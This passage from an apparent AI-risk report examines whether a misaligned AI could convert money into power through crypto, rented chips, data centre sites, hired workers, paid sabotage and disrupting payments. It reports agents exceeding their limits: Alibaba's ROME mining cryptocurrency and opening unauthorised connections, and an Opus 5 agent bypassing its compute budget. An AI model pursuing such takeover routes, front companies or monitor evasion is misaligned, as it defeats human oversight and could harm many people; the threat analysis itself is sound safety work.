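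US authorities blame North Korea for both the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft and the 2025 Bybit theft, which makes them more useful to compare than most thefts. In 2016, banks saved most of the money by refusing to make the transfers. Bangladesh recovered only about a third of the $101 million that left New York, so the banks were much better at stopping payments than at reversing them. Bybit had no bank between itself and the cryptocurrency network to question the transfer. But the thieves had also had nine years to improve, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the kind of money.

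Stolen money is easier to freeze or recover on some blockchains than on others. In 2016 a thief took ether worth about $50 million from an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and most of the network agreed to change the ledger so that investors could get it back. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. After thieves took $292 million from the service Kelp DAO in April 2026, the council moved 30,766 ether out of their reach, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* adds that law enforcement had given the council information about the thieves' identity.

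Arbitrum's users wanted to return the frozen ether to the hack's victims, but a federal court in New York authorised an order that stopped them, as Crypto News Australia's *US Court Freezes Arbitrum Hack Funds, Derails DAO Compensation Plan* reports. People with old terrorism-related judgments against North Korea had promptly claimed the ether, saying it was North Korean and therefore theirs to collect. Their judgments total $696 million, according to *North Korea Victims Fight Crypto Co. Over $71M Frozen Funds* (Setty, 2026). Arbitrum describes itself as decentralised, but some people could move the money, and a court could give them orders. An AI would presumably avoid keeping its savings on such networks, which would leave it fewer places to put them.

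In the nickel case, traders lost profits they thought they had earned lawfully. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, passing $100,000 a tonne. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled the day's trades. Two financial firms that lost profits, Elliott Associates and Jane Street, sued for about $470 million in total, but the English courts sided with the exchange in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024. Nobody had accused the firms of wrongdoing. The exchange cancelled the trades because it considered the market disorderly, and its rules allowed it to do so. The trades had not yet settled, so it didn't have to recover money from anyone. An AI that planned to get rich through one hugely profitable week of trading would face the same risk, even if nobody had recognised its actions as hostile.

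### Getting the key

The Prince Group case is the best evidence that a state can seize bitcoin from a private wallet. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice charged Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, over scam centres that it said used forced labour. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. The department also announced that it held 127,271 bitcoin belonging to Chen and asked a court to make the seizure permanent. According to the department, Chen had kept the keys himself, so it could not have obtained the coins by ordering an exchange to hand them over. The department did not explain how it had gained control of them, and Chen was still free at the time.

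The table's perfect score for this case is misleading, because the $15 billion includes only the coins that the government found. Still, it was the largest forfeiture the department had ever sought, and it targeted a rich man with strong reasons to protect his keys. An AI would have to keep its key on computers that it mostly did not own. It could lose everything if somebody switched off the machine holding its only copy. Keeping a hundred copies would prevent that, but would give investigators or thieves a hundred places to find the key.

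An attacker might sometimes be able to calculate a private key instead of having to find it. Bitcoin and Ethereum protect their users' coins with signatures based on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The network checks each signature against a public key, and today's computers would take far too long to calculate the private key from the public one using publicly known methods. A large enough quantum computer could do it, and so could anyone who found a serious enough flaw in the mathematics.

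Anyone who could forge these signatures could spend other people's coins without stealing a key. An AI that secretly learned how to do this could steal a great deal, but large thefts on a public ledger would soon cause alarm and destroy the value of the stolen coins. An AI that relied on cryptocurrency for its savings could also lose them this way, like any other holder, perhaps to a government that had learned of the weakness early.

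Banks use cryptography too, mainly to check that instructions come from the right person. A forged instruction could cause a wrong payment, but the bank could correct its own records afterwards, and other banks could freeze money that had left. A blockchain's users would have to agree on a new kind of signature and then each move their coins to it. This would probably take months or years, and coins whose owners had lost their keys would stay exposed. A flaw that allowed forgery would therefore threaten an AI's savings more on a blockchain than in a bank.

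### North Korea

North Korea may be the clearest example of a holder that can buy weapons with money most of the world is trying to freeze. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which 11 countries set up in October 2024 to watch for breaches of UN sanctions, has traced links between the country's cryptocurrency thefts and state bodies on the UN's sanctions list. The team found that North Korea stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the State Department later put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion. Most of that came from a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That theft made up about 40% of all the cryptocurrency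 stolen worldwide that year, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025).

The monitoring team says the money goes into programmes for nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles. It also found officials using stablecoins to trade military equipment and raw materials, including copper, which is used in munitions. A UN panel of experts reported in 2024 that, by some governments' estimates, cyber operations paid for about 40% of the country's work on weapons of mass destruction. So even without a friendly legal system, stolen digital money has bought physical goods with military uses, through deals that no court would enforce and partly in tokens that issuers could have frozen.

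The obvious explanation is that North Korea was already an armed state. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than two years before the Bitcoin network began, and had been testing ballistic missiles since the 1980s. It had factories, engineers and an army of about a million people. The stolen money buys copper for munitions plants that already exist. Without the thefts, North Korea would probably still have built weapons, but fewer and more slowly.

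Being a state also helps North Korea keep the money. The hackers work for a government that will not arrest or extradite them, and foreign police cannot raid its offices. Bybit has sued North Korea and its military intelligence agency in Washington, but a judgment alone may be worth little, as the holders of those $696 million in judgments have found. When North Korea buys copper, the seller is dealing with a government that has ports and will want to buy again next year. Some governments also find North Korea useful. The monitoring team's first report, in May 2025, covered unlawful military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

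An AI that stole $2 billion would have little of this. It might match North Korea's hackers at theft, and AI may already be helping them. Two thefts in April 2026 brought in almost $600 million, and investigators think North Korean groups used AI to choose targets and design the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). The AI could probably find a dealer who would sell it copper for stablecoins. But the dealer would need a delivery address, and the police could visit that address in nearly every country.

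## What money buys: computing power, sites and human labour

Computing power is easier for an AI to buy than physical sites or human labour because it can be rented without a delivery address. The customer's programs run on chips in somebody else's building, and the results come back over the internet. For each of the three, an AI would have to find a willing seller, pay, wait for delivery, and stop anyone from taking the purchase back.

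### Renting chips

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once, and Nvidia makes most of the best ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly rents for four Nvidia chips on 28 November 2026. The table lists them from oldest to newest, and its last column shows how many of each a customer could rent for a year at those rents with $1.5 billion, roughly what the Bybit thieves took.

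| Chip | Rent per hour | Rent per year | Chips that $1.5 billion would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $26,000 | 58,000 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $60,000 | 25,000 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $83,000 | 18,000 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $95,000 | 16,000 |

Karnofsky guessed that a human-level AI system would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ for the arithmetic that AI uses, but programs might reach a third of that in practice, so one H100 could run just over three copies. Each copy would then cost about $7,800 a year, about a quarter of the $32,000 it would have cost at 2021 prices. If Karnofsky's guess is right, $1.5 billion would pay for about 190,000 copies for a year.

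That many copies could do a great deal of research, but the AI's opponents would have far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is roughly $740 billion, and

$1.5 billion ÷ $740 billion ≈ 0.2%.

The comparison is rough, since not all of the $740 billion is spent on AI. But much of what the companies buy will last for years, while the AI would have no chips left when its one-year rental ended.

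An AI that tried to grow by selling its work would also have found it harder to make a profit in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose over the year, while cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed down the prices customers pay to use AI models. Businesses used more AI, but their spending on it slowed sharply. Karnofsky's AI workers have to earn more than they cost to run, which is harder when chip rents rise and the price of AI work falls. An AI that already had money could instead benefit by buying other models' work cheaply, although it would be revealing its plans to systems that their developers monitor.

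Chips may be getting easier to find. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some start-ups rented too many. EconoTimes reported that three of the four rents rose in the last week of November, so the glut had not reached the whole market. If the glut lasts, an AI will have more sellers to choose from. A start-up with servers it doesn't need also has more reason than a big cloud company to accept any customer who pays.

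Customers can rent small amounts of computing power quickly. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises hourly rentals that start in about 90 seconds and whole physical servers within one to three days. The company also lets customers' software place the orders, so no person has to fill in a form. But few companies have enough spare chips to fill an order for 16,000, and those that do will want a signed contract, probably a deposit, and a conversation with somebody at the customer's firm.

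### Who checks the customer

Sellers of computing power usually ask for a bank card or account, which can be traced to a customer the bank has identified. Some sellers accept cryptocurrency, and a small customer who pays on time may never speak to anyone.

The United States tightened its rules for large customers in November 2026, but it was targeting Chinese companies rather than escaped AI systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain foreign firms. These are firms headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of an official measure of chip performance,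 or about 760 H100s based on Nvidia's specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from using remote access to get around limits on shipping the chips themselves.

A data centre with a big customer therefore has a reason to find out where the customer's parent company is, but not whether a human runs it. Harrow Storage, with a British address and a human director, would pass. The rule still matters to an AI because it gives sellers practice at checking who is behind the company that signs the contract. The rule also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's work among them.

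Governments and manufacturers can also cut off whole regions. EconoTimes reported the same week that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries as Washington tightened its controls. An AI that had chosen one of those countries because customers there faced few questions might soon have little computing power to rent.

The cloud company keeps possession of the chips Harrow rents. It can end the rental and erase the machine within minutes, and its terms will usually let it do so without waiting for a court. Harrow could rent from several companies so that no single one could stop it, but each additional company might become suspicious. Harrow would keep its finished work after a rental ended if it had saved a copy elsewhere.

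### Computing power that someone else pays for

An AI that already runs on its developer's chips may not need to rent any. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

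The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured system, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then checked the times of the alerts against its records of the agent's activity and found that the alerts matched episodes in which ROME had been running code. The agent had used some of the chips for mining and had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither helped with its assigned tasks.

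This is one of the clearest cases of an AI using computing power for something its developers would reject, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems want money. ROME learned by trial and error, with rewards for success, and the team calls the mining a side effect of letting it use tools on its own during this training. The team did not report any particular sum earned or any attempt by the agent to buy something. Mining also turns computing power into money, which is the reverse of the step that the takeover stories depend on.

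*RSIGym* (2026), which describes a testing environment for AI agents that do AI research, reports a smaller incident. One agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 5, found a way to use AI models outside the budget the researchers had set for it. It first checked that the requests left its balance unchanged. A second AI system monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after the agent had used about six cents' worth of computing.

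Both agents took computing power their operators were already paying for, which was quicker than earning money and needed no front company. An AI inside a large developer could get access in the same way to far more chips than a stolen $1.5 billion could rent. But the owner of the chips can check what they are being used for. A separate monitor caught the Opus 5 agent shortly after it began, while at Alibaba the first warning came from the firewall, and the team had to trace it to the agent. A misaligned AI with its own money might want to rent chips to escape that kind of monitoring, even if it could use its developer's for free.

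### Land, electricity and permission

An AI that rents chips depends on the company that owns them. To run its own, it would need a building with enough electricity, which is harder to find than floor space. A modern AI chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 16,000 B300s in the table would need about 33 megawatts, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes. An ordinary warehouse might have a one-megawatt connection. Harrow could run about 500 chips on that before it had to ask the electricity company for more.

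Developers commonly budget around $10 million a megawatt for a data centre's building and electrical equipment, excluding chips. At that rate, a 33-megawatt site would cost about $330 million, which an AI with $1.5 billion could afford.

The delay is more of a problem. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight. Waiting times for transformers and cables had roughly doubled in three years. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the local electricity company has told its largest new customers they might wait up to seven years for a connection.

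Money can shorten these delays considerably. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days, by its own account. It moved into an empty appliance factory and generated much of its electricity with mobile gas turbines, since the grid could not yet supply enough. Environmental lawyers and people living nearby objected that the turbines had no air pollution permits, and the county approved 15 of them only in July 2025. The case suggests that a rich buyer does not always have to wait years. But xAI had Musk, one of the world's most famous men, asking on its behalf, and the site drew national news coverage, which a hidden AI would want to avoid.

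Another shortcut is to buy a company that already has power connections. In 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, offered about $9 billion for Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company with around 1.3 gigawatts of power. That is about $7 million a megawatt. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer because many thought the company was worth more. An AI could make similar offers through a front company and might well find a smaller seller who accepted. It would then own a site that already had permits, trained staff and neighbours who were used to it.

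Speed matters more to an AI than to most buyers. If its developer replaces its models every few months, as Karnofsky's argument about waiting assumes, a site that opens in three years is useless to the AI unless a copy of it has escaped or its successor shares its goals. A rented server that starts in 90 seconds suits the AI much better, even though the provider can switch the server off.

### Forty defeats in forty-one votes

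On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided on 41 local measures that would place various restrictions on building data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota.

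The data centre industry lost these votes even though it includes some of the richest companies in the world and could offer these places construction work and tax revenue. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were more concerned about their electricity bills, land use and losing local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were also angry about pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years before the election.

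These votes are good evidence that money does not reliably buy local consent, but they do little to show that a buyer could not find a site. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 41 places are not typical, and the United States has thousands of other towns. A developer who loses in one town can apply in another or build abroad. Some of the measures may also only delay a project.

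None of the opposition depended on anyone suspecting an AI, so an AI's front company could face it too. People who worry about their electricity bills will ask who owns the site, how much power it will use and what it is for, and they will ask at public meetings with local reporters present. The company has to answer consistently for years, and it cannot easily move a half-built data centre if people stop believing the answers. Karnofsky's headquarters would be easier to hide if it were too small for neighbours to notice, but then it would hold hundreds of chips rather than thousands.

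A site's fixed address makes it easy to take back from an AI, but an AI using rented computing power can move to another provider overnight if it has kept a copy of its software and data.

### Hiring people by the errand

An AI with no body needs people for nearly all physical work, including constructing buildings, installing machines and repairing both. On RentAHuman.ai, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents can post jobs, choose applicants and hold payment until the work is done. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch.

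*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels designed for software instead of through the website. People can use those channels too, so some of the 99 may not have come from AI agents. But some accounts posted a new listing about every 30 seconds, which suggests that the posting was automated. Software may also have posted listings through the website, where the researchers could not distinguish them from listings posted by people.

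The median pay was $25 per worker. An account named Clawdia posted a job for someone to bring a cold soft drink to a particular door in Barcelona at 19:30. Another account posted a $90 job for a designer to plan a robot shell for it, saying it needed a body, and received 31 applications. One automated system hired people to ring a public library and confirm its opening hours. Most jobs could be done from anywhere. The paper counts only 14 listings that required a worker on site, although the percentage printed beside that number implies 25.

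Far more people wanted work than got it. Mehta and Deshkumar write that "295/303 (97.4%)" of the listings had been filled or partly filled, but this contradicts their own status table, in which 168 listings were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50. The 295 must be a count of places. One listing can offer hundreds of places, and the paper attributes 194 of the 295 to only nine listings. All 303 together offered 12,049 places, so the share filled was

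295 ÷ 12,049 ≈ 2.4%.

Another table in the paper gives the figure as 0.8%. The number of applications is also uncertain, because the text gives 50,953 but the figures for each channel add up to 29,953. Whichever is right, there were at least 100 applications for every filled place.

Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no place filled. One researcher's experience may explain some of them. The researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did so as the listing asked and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar think requesters systematically used the application stage to get work done without paying. Many requesters may instead have lost interest and closed their listings.

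The study covers the first two weeks of a heavily publicised site, and more than half of the listings date from the launch week, so it provides little evidence of how such markets work once they settle down. It does show that many people will apply for a job from an employer they know almost nothing about. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all those that came through the software channels.

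### Shops with an AI manager

Several companies have tested whether an AI can manage an ongoing operation, rather than a one-off errand such as getting a drink. They began with very small shops.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. Employees of Andon Labs, the company that ran the trial with Anthropic, filled the shelves for an hourly fee. Customers talked the AI into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

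Newer models did better later that year and mostly made a profit. But after a report of shoplifting, the AI offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. That winter, journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar machine to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost more than $1,000.

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI called Luna a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. Luna found painters and a builder, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. This is closer to what a misaligned AI would want than the RentAHuman listings are, because the same people come back each day and learn how the shop runs. But Andon Labs signed the lease, legally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and can dismiss Luna at any time.

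The early failures are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than the one that sold the metal cubes. The trials' reliance on human help has changed less. Somebody with a legal identity had signed for the premises, and most of the people involved either wanted the AI to succeed or were amusing themselves. None of the trials tested what employees would do if they discovered their manager had been hiding something from them.

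### Paying strangers to do harm

An AI that expects resistance may need to pay people for harmful acts as well as harmless errands. European police and courts have a good deal of evidence on whether anonymous pay can buy such acts, because criminal gangs and people working for Russia have been recruiting strangers online for several years.

In March 2024 a fire did about £1 million of damage to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man with no background in espionage, had organised it after getting in touch online with people acting for Wagner. Police arrested Earl within weeks, before his group could carry out further plans, and in October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Five other men received between seven and twelve years. In messages shown in court, the people who ordered the fire complained that Earl's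 group had acted too soon and told him that they could not pay for it.

Two months after the Leyton fire, a 17-year-old Ukrainian set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said that the teenager had been promised €10,000 and a BMW, and that the order led back to Russian military intelligence. In November 2025, a court sentenced the teenager to three years and four months.

Criminal gangs buy violence in much the same way. Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a task force in April 2025 against gangs that recruit people online, many of them teenagers, to carry out attacks for money. In the task force's first six months, police in the participating countries arrested 193 people and accused 84 of them of being recruiters, so recruiters do not always stay anonymous.

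Anonymous pay therefore does buy harmful acts, sometimes for small sums. Court cases understate how well the method works because they leave out recruits who were never caught. They also overstate it because they leave out people who ignored or reported the offer, who are presumably the majority. Unlike the Leyton organisers, an AI could not be arrested, and it could talk to thousands of possible recruits at once. But AI developers train their models to refuse such requests and look for misuse, so a misaligned AI that relied on other companies' models to recruit people would risk exposing itself.

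Even successful sabotage gives the buyer very little to use. The people who paid for the Leyton warehouse fire did not gain control of the warehouse. Repeated attacks might give an AI some power by frightening people into doing what it wanted, but they would also alert governments to an enemy and give them a reason to find out who was paying. Russia can accept that risk because its officials are safe at home, but an AI with servers in other people's buildings does not have that protection.

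### Why errands do not add up to an organisation

$1 million would pay for 40,000 errands at $25 each, or employ about ten experienced construction workers for a year at $100,000 each. An AI that wanted a data centre would do much better with the workers, and the economist Ronald Coase explained why in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Buying every task separately means finding someone to do it, agreeing a price and writing down exactly what is wanted. Companies employ people because it is often cheaper to have someone agree in advance to do whatever reasonable work comes up.

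Suppose Harrow needs 40 separate jobs to install its 500 chips, and that each stranger does the job properly 95% of the time. The chance that all 40 go right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

A permanent technician would notice that the cooling pipes did not match the drawings and fix them before the chips overheated, while a stranger paid only to deliver the pipes would leave without checking them. An AI manager reduces this problem because it can write very detailed instructions, check photographs of each job and hire someone else when one goes wrong. It also never tires of paperwork, which is much of what Coase thought made markets expensive to use. If mistakes are visible and cheap to correct, Harrow might get its chips installed through one-off jobs for only a little more than a normal firm would pay.

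Harrow cannot correct a report to the police in the same way. If 200 people work on the site over a year, and each has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious enough to report it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Hired armies have the same weakness, only worse, since their members can hardly miss what they are for.

People who take the argument from money seriously reply that the workers need not know what the site is for. Someone who only installs air conditioning has nothing to report. If this ignorance lowers each worker's chance of reporting the site to 0.1%, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 18%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a worker can learn from a single task. Workers on ordinary construction usually learn little, and thousands of electricians have wired data centres without asking what the computers would calculate.

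A large historical example supports the reply. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. They turned dials and watched gauges for years, and most did not know what they were making until the government announced it. But they knew they were working for their own government in a war, and most trusted it. The army guarded the site, and security officers dealt with people who talked. Even so, Soviet intelligence had a source there. An AI would not have the guards or the workers' patriotism, though it might need far fewer people.

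Relying on workers' ignorance works best when they have ordinary jobs at what looks like an ordinary company, as they do in Luna's shop. A permanent staff gives the AI most of what Coase valued in a firm, including people who notice problems and solve them without instructions. But these people also have months to see invoices, meet suppliers and wonder why they have never met the owner. The AI could limit what they see by giving each of them a narrow job, but it would then lose some of the judgement it hired them for.

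Staff who do not know the purpose of their work have no loyalty to that purpose. Harrow's technicians might keep its chips running for years, do the work well and even like their employer. But if police officers came with a warrant, the technicians would probably let them in and show them how to cut the power.

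## What happens when payments stop

An AI that cannot count on paid staff to defend a site might instead pressure people by cutting off their money. For example, a fraud filter at Bank A could block the wages of Harrow Storage's technicians. If an AI could block payments across a whole country, people might give it what it wanted to make it stop. The strength of the threat depends on how long people and firms can manage without payments, and how soon somebody finds another way to pay them.

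### How long a firm can go without money

A missed payment does not stop work by itself, since a driver whose wages are late still has a lorry and fuel. The damage starts when people run out of money or stop expecting to be paid. The table gives rough typical delays before this happens.

| What goes wrong | Usual delay before it hurts | What keeps things going meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Shops cannot take cards | Minutes | Cash, another payment network, a written record of the debt |
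| Banks cannot pay each other | Hours to a day | Longer opening hours, or banks crediting customers on trust |
| Staff miss their wages | A week to a month | Savings and advances |
| Suppliers go unpaid and stop delivering | Often 30 to 60 days, but none if they want payment first | Stocks, other suppliers, longer credit |
| A firm runs out of cash | Weeks | Loans and the owners' own money |

The JPMorgan Chase Institute studied about 600,000 small American businesses in *Cash Is King* (2016). The median business held enough cash to cover 27 days of spending if no more money came in, and the median restaurant held enough for 16 days.

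Suppose Harrow spends £10,000 a day and has £270,000 at Bank A. If an AI stops only Harrow's customers from paying, Harrow can carry on for 27 days. If the AI also stops Harrow's outgoing payments, Harrow immediately cannot spend any of the £270,000 and will miss its next payday. But Harrow can then show its suppliers that it has the money, which gives them more reason to wait. They will be even more patient if every firm in the country has the same problem, because when only one firm fails to pay, it looks as if it is going bust.

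### Ireland without its main banks

A pay dispute closed Ireland's main banks, which held about 60% of the country's deposits, from 1 May until 17 November 1970. Antoin Murphy's *Money in an economy without banks* (1978), the classic study of the closure, describes how people kept writing cheques on accounts at the closed banks. Sellers accepted them although nobody could turn them into money until the banks reopened, so a cheque became a personal IOU with no repayment date.

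This worked because many buyers and sellers knew each other. Common Dreams' *We Can All Get by Quite Well Without Banks* (2015) recounts that Ireland's 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops stood in for the banks, since their owners had a fair idea of who could pay. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes a publican near Dublin who held cheques for thousands of pounds without worrying, but took them only from regulars. Shops also collected more notes than they could use and swapped them for cheques from firms that needed cash for wages.

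The economy held up well. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, reports Murphy's finding that retail sales were significantly below normal in only two of seven months. The industry confederation heard of no firm that had to stop production. But firms had to work much harder to pay people. The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970* reported that cash for wages grew scarce within three weeks. Norman and Zimmerman found that 60% of firms had reassigned staff to find other ways to handle money, and one builder who employed ten people said he would otherwise have hired thirty.

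A shorter closure in 1966 may have done more harm. Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026) found in *Banks and the Economy* that the Irish economy grew by 0.8% that year, when official and independent forecasters had expected 3.5% to 3.8%. Investment in buildings and machinery fell by 3% instead of growing by 5% or 6%. Other strikes took place that year, so the bank closure does not explain the whole gap. Output was weakest in the first two months of the closure, which fits the idea that people needed time to adapt.

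Krueger argues that the 1970 arrangements could not have lasted much longer. Each person or firm could honour all its cheques on reopening day only if

(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W,

where R is the value of cheques it had received, f the share of them that would bounce, D its frozen bank deposit, C its cash, O the overdraft its bank would allow, and W the value of cheques it had written. Take a shop that received and wrote £1,000 of cheques a month, and had £300 in deposits, cash and overdraft combined. If 5% of the cheques it received were bad, it lost £50 a month and could last six months. The £300 stayed the same while the pile of cheques grew.

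A shop could protect itself by writing fewer cheques than it received, but the whole country could not, because every cheque received was written by somebody else. If everyone had tried, spending would have fallen. By the autumn, about 60% of retailers in a central bank survey were either unsure how far they would keep accepting cheques if the closure continued or willing to accept them only for a limited time. After the banks reopened, bankruptcies were unusually common and police investigated ten times as many frauds as normal. The banks prevented worse damage by letting customers overdraw.

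A modern country would start with less cash than Ireland had before the 1970 bank closure, when about half of households received their income in notes and coins. Most Irish people were also used to cheques, which need only a pen. They had warning, could spend British pounds, and could use the smaller banks that stayed open. An online shop today knows too little about its customers to safely accept IOUs from them. But most people now have several ways to pay, and if one bank or card network fails, the others keep working. An AI might also try to block workarounds, which nobody did in Ireland.

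### Change Healthcare

In February 2024, payments stopped without warning across much of American health care. Change Healthcare, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes bills and approvals between insurers and the doctors, hospitals and pharmacies they pay. It handled about 45% of US health care transactions, according to a letter from Senators Wyden and Warren (2025). On 21 February it learned of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, and took some services offline to contain the damage.

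Three weeks later, 82% of hospitals said the attack had affected their cash flow, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024), a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals. Of those, more than a third said it had affected over half of their revenue. Doctors' practices had smaller reserves. In the American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), an informal survey from about five weeks after the attack, 31% of practices had been unable to pay their staff and 44% had been unable to buy supplies, but only 15% had cut their opening hours. When the American Medical Association asked again in late April, 34% could not pay their staff, and the share that had cut hours was still 15%.

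Practices in trouble were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the national figures may have been lower. Most of the practices that could not pay staff stayed open. More than half of the respondents had used their own money to cover expenses. Staff presumably expected to be paid eventually, and many would not have abandoned patients over late wages.

UnitedHealth and the federal government then replaced much of the missing money with about $12.3 billion in loans and advance payments. UnitedHealth began offering interest-free loans nine days after the attack, at first on strict terms, and eventually lent $9.03 billion, according to *Providers repay $5.8B in Change Healthcare cyberattack loans* (Becker's Hospital Review). The federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, paid hospitals and doctors about $3.3 billion in advance and had recovered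 over 96% of it by June 2024 (CMS, 2024).

The federal advances to hospitals were poorly targeted. *CMS Overpaid Many Hospitals After Change Healthcare Cyberattack, While Hundreds Missed Out* (Asser, 2025) describes a University of Minnesota study of the payments. Hospitals that received advances had lost 66% of their Medicare revenue over the first six weeks, compared with the year before. The median recipient got $314,302 more than it had lost, while 312 hospitals with meaningful losses got nothing, partly because hospitals had to apply.

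Patients suffered sooner than they would have from missed payments alone, because Change also carried insurers' approvals for treatment. In the hospital survey, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care. One doctor described a patient who went two months without a drug and became much sicker. A hospital has time to borrow when a payment is missed, but a missing approval can cut off a patient's drug the same day. An AI that controlled such a system could therefore do physical harm faster than one that controlled only payments.

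### A day without settlement in Europe

On 27 February 2025 a defective hardware component disabled the European Central Bank's main settlement systems, according to ESMA's *The treatment of settlement fails with respect to the CSDR penalty mechanism*, a statement from the EU's markets regulator. These systems settle more than €3 trillion of payments and trades a day. That evening Reuters' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* (2025) reported that ordinary bank customers had not felt the outage.

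Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) found that an outage in the European Central Bank's payment system had blocked welfare payments to more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor people in Greece, along with many Austrian salaries and pensions. The central bank took ten hours to find and fix the fault. Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025) describes how banks kept adding payments to the queue. As a result, most people's money arrived hours late.

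A week without settlement would have been much harder. Each bank would have had to decide whether to credit its customers with money it had not yet received, much as Irish publicans decided whose cheques to take. Two more outages followed in the summer of 2026, both from a software update, and the central bank fixed the second in under an hour, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. These outages were accidents, so engineers could concentrate on repairs, but an AI that caused one from inside the system might also interfere with the repairs.

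### The flash crash

Trading software can disrupt prices within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price, according to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9% on the day.

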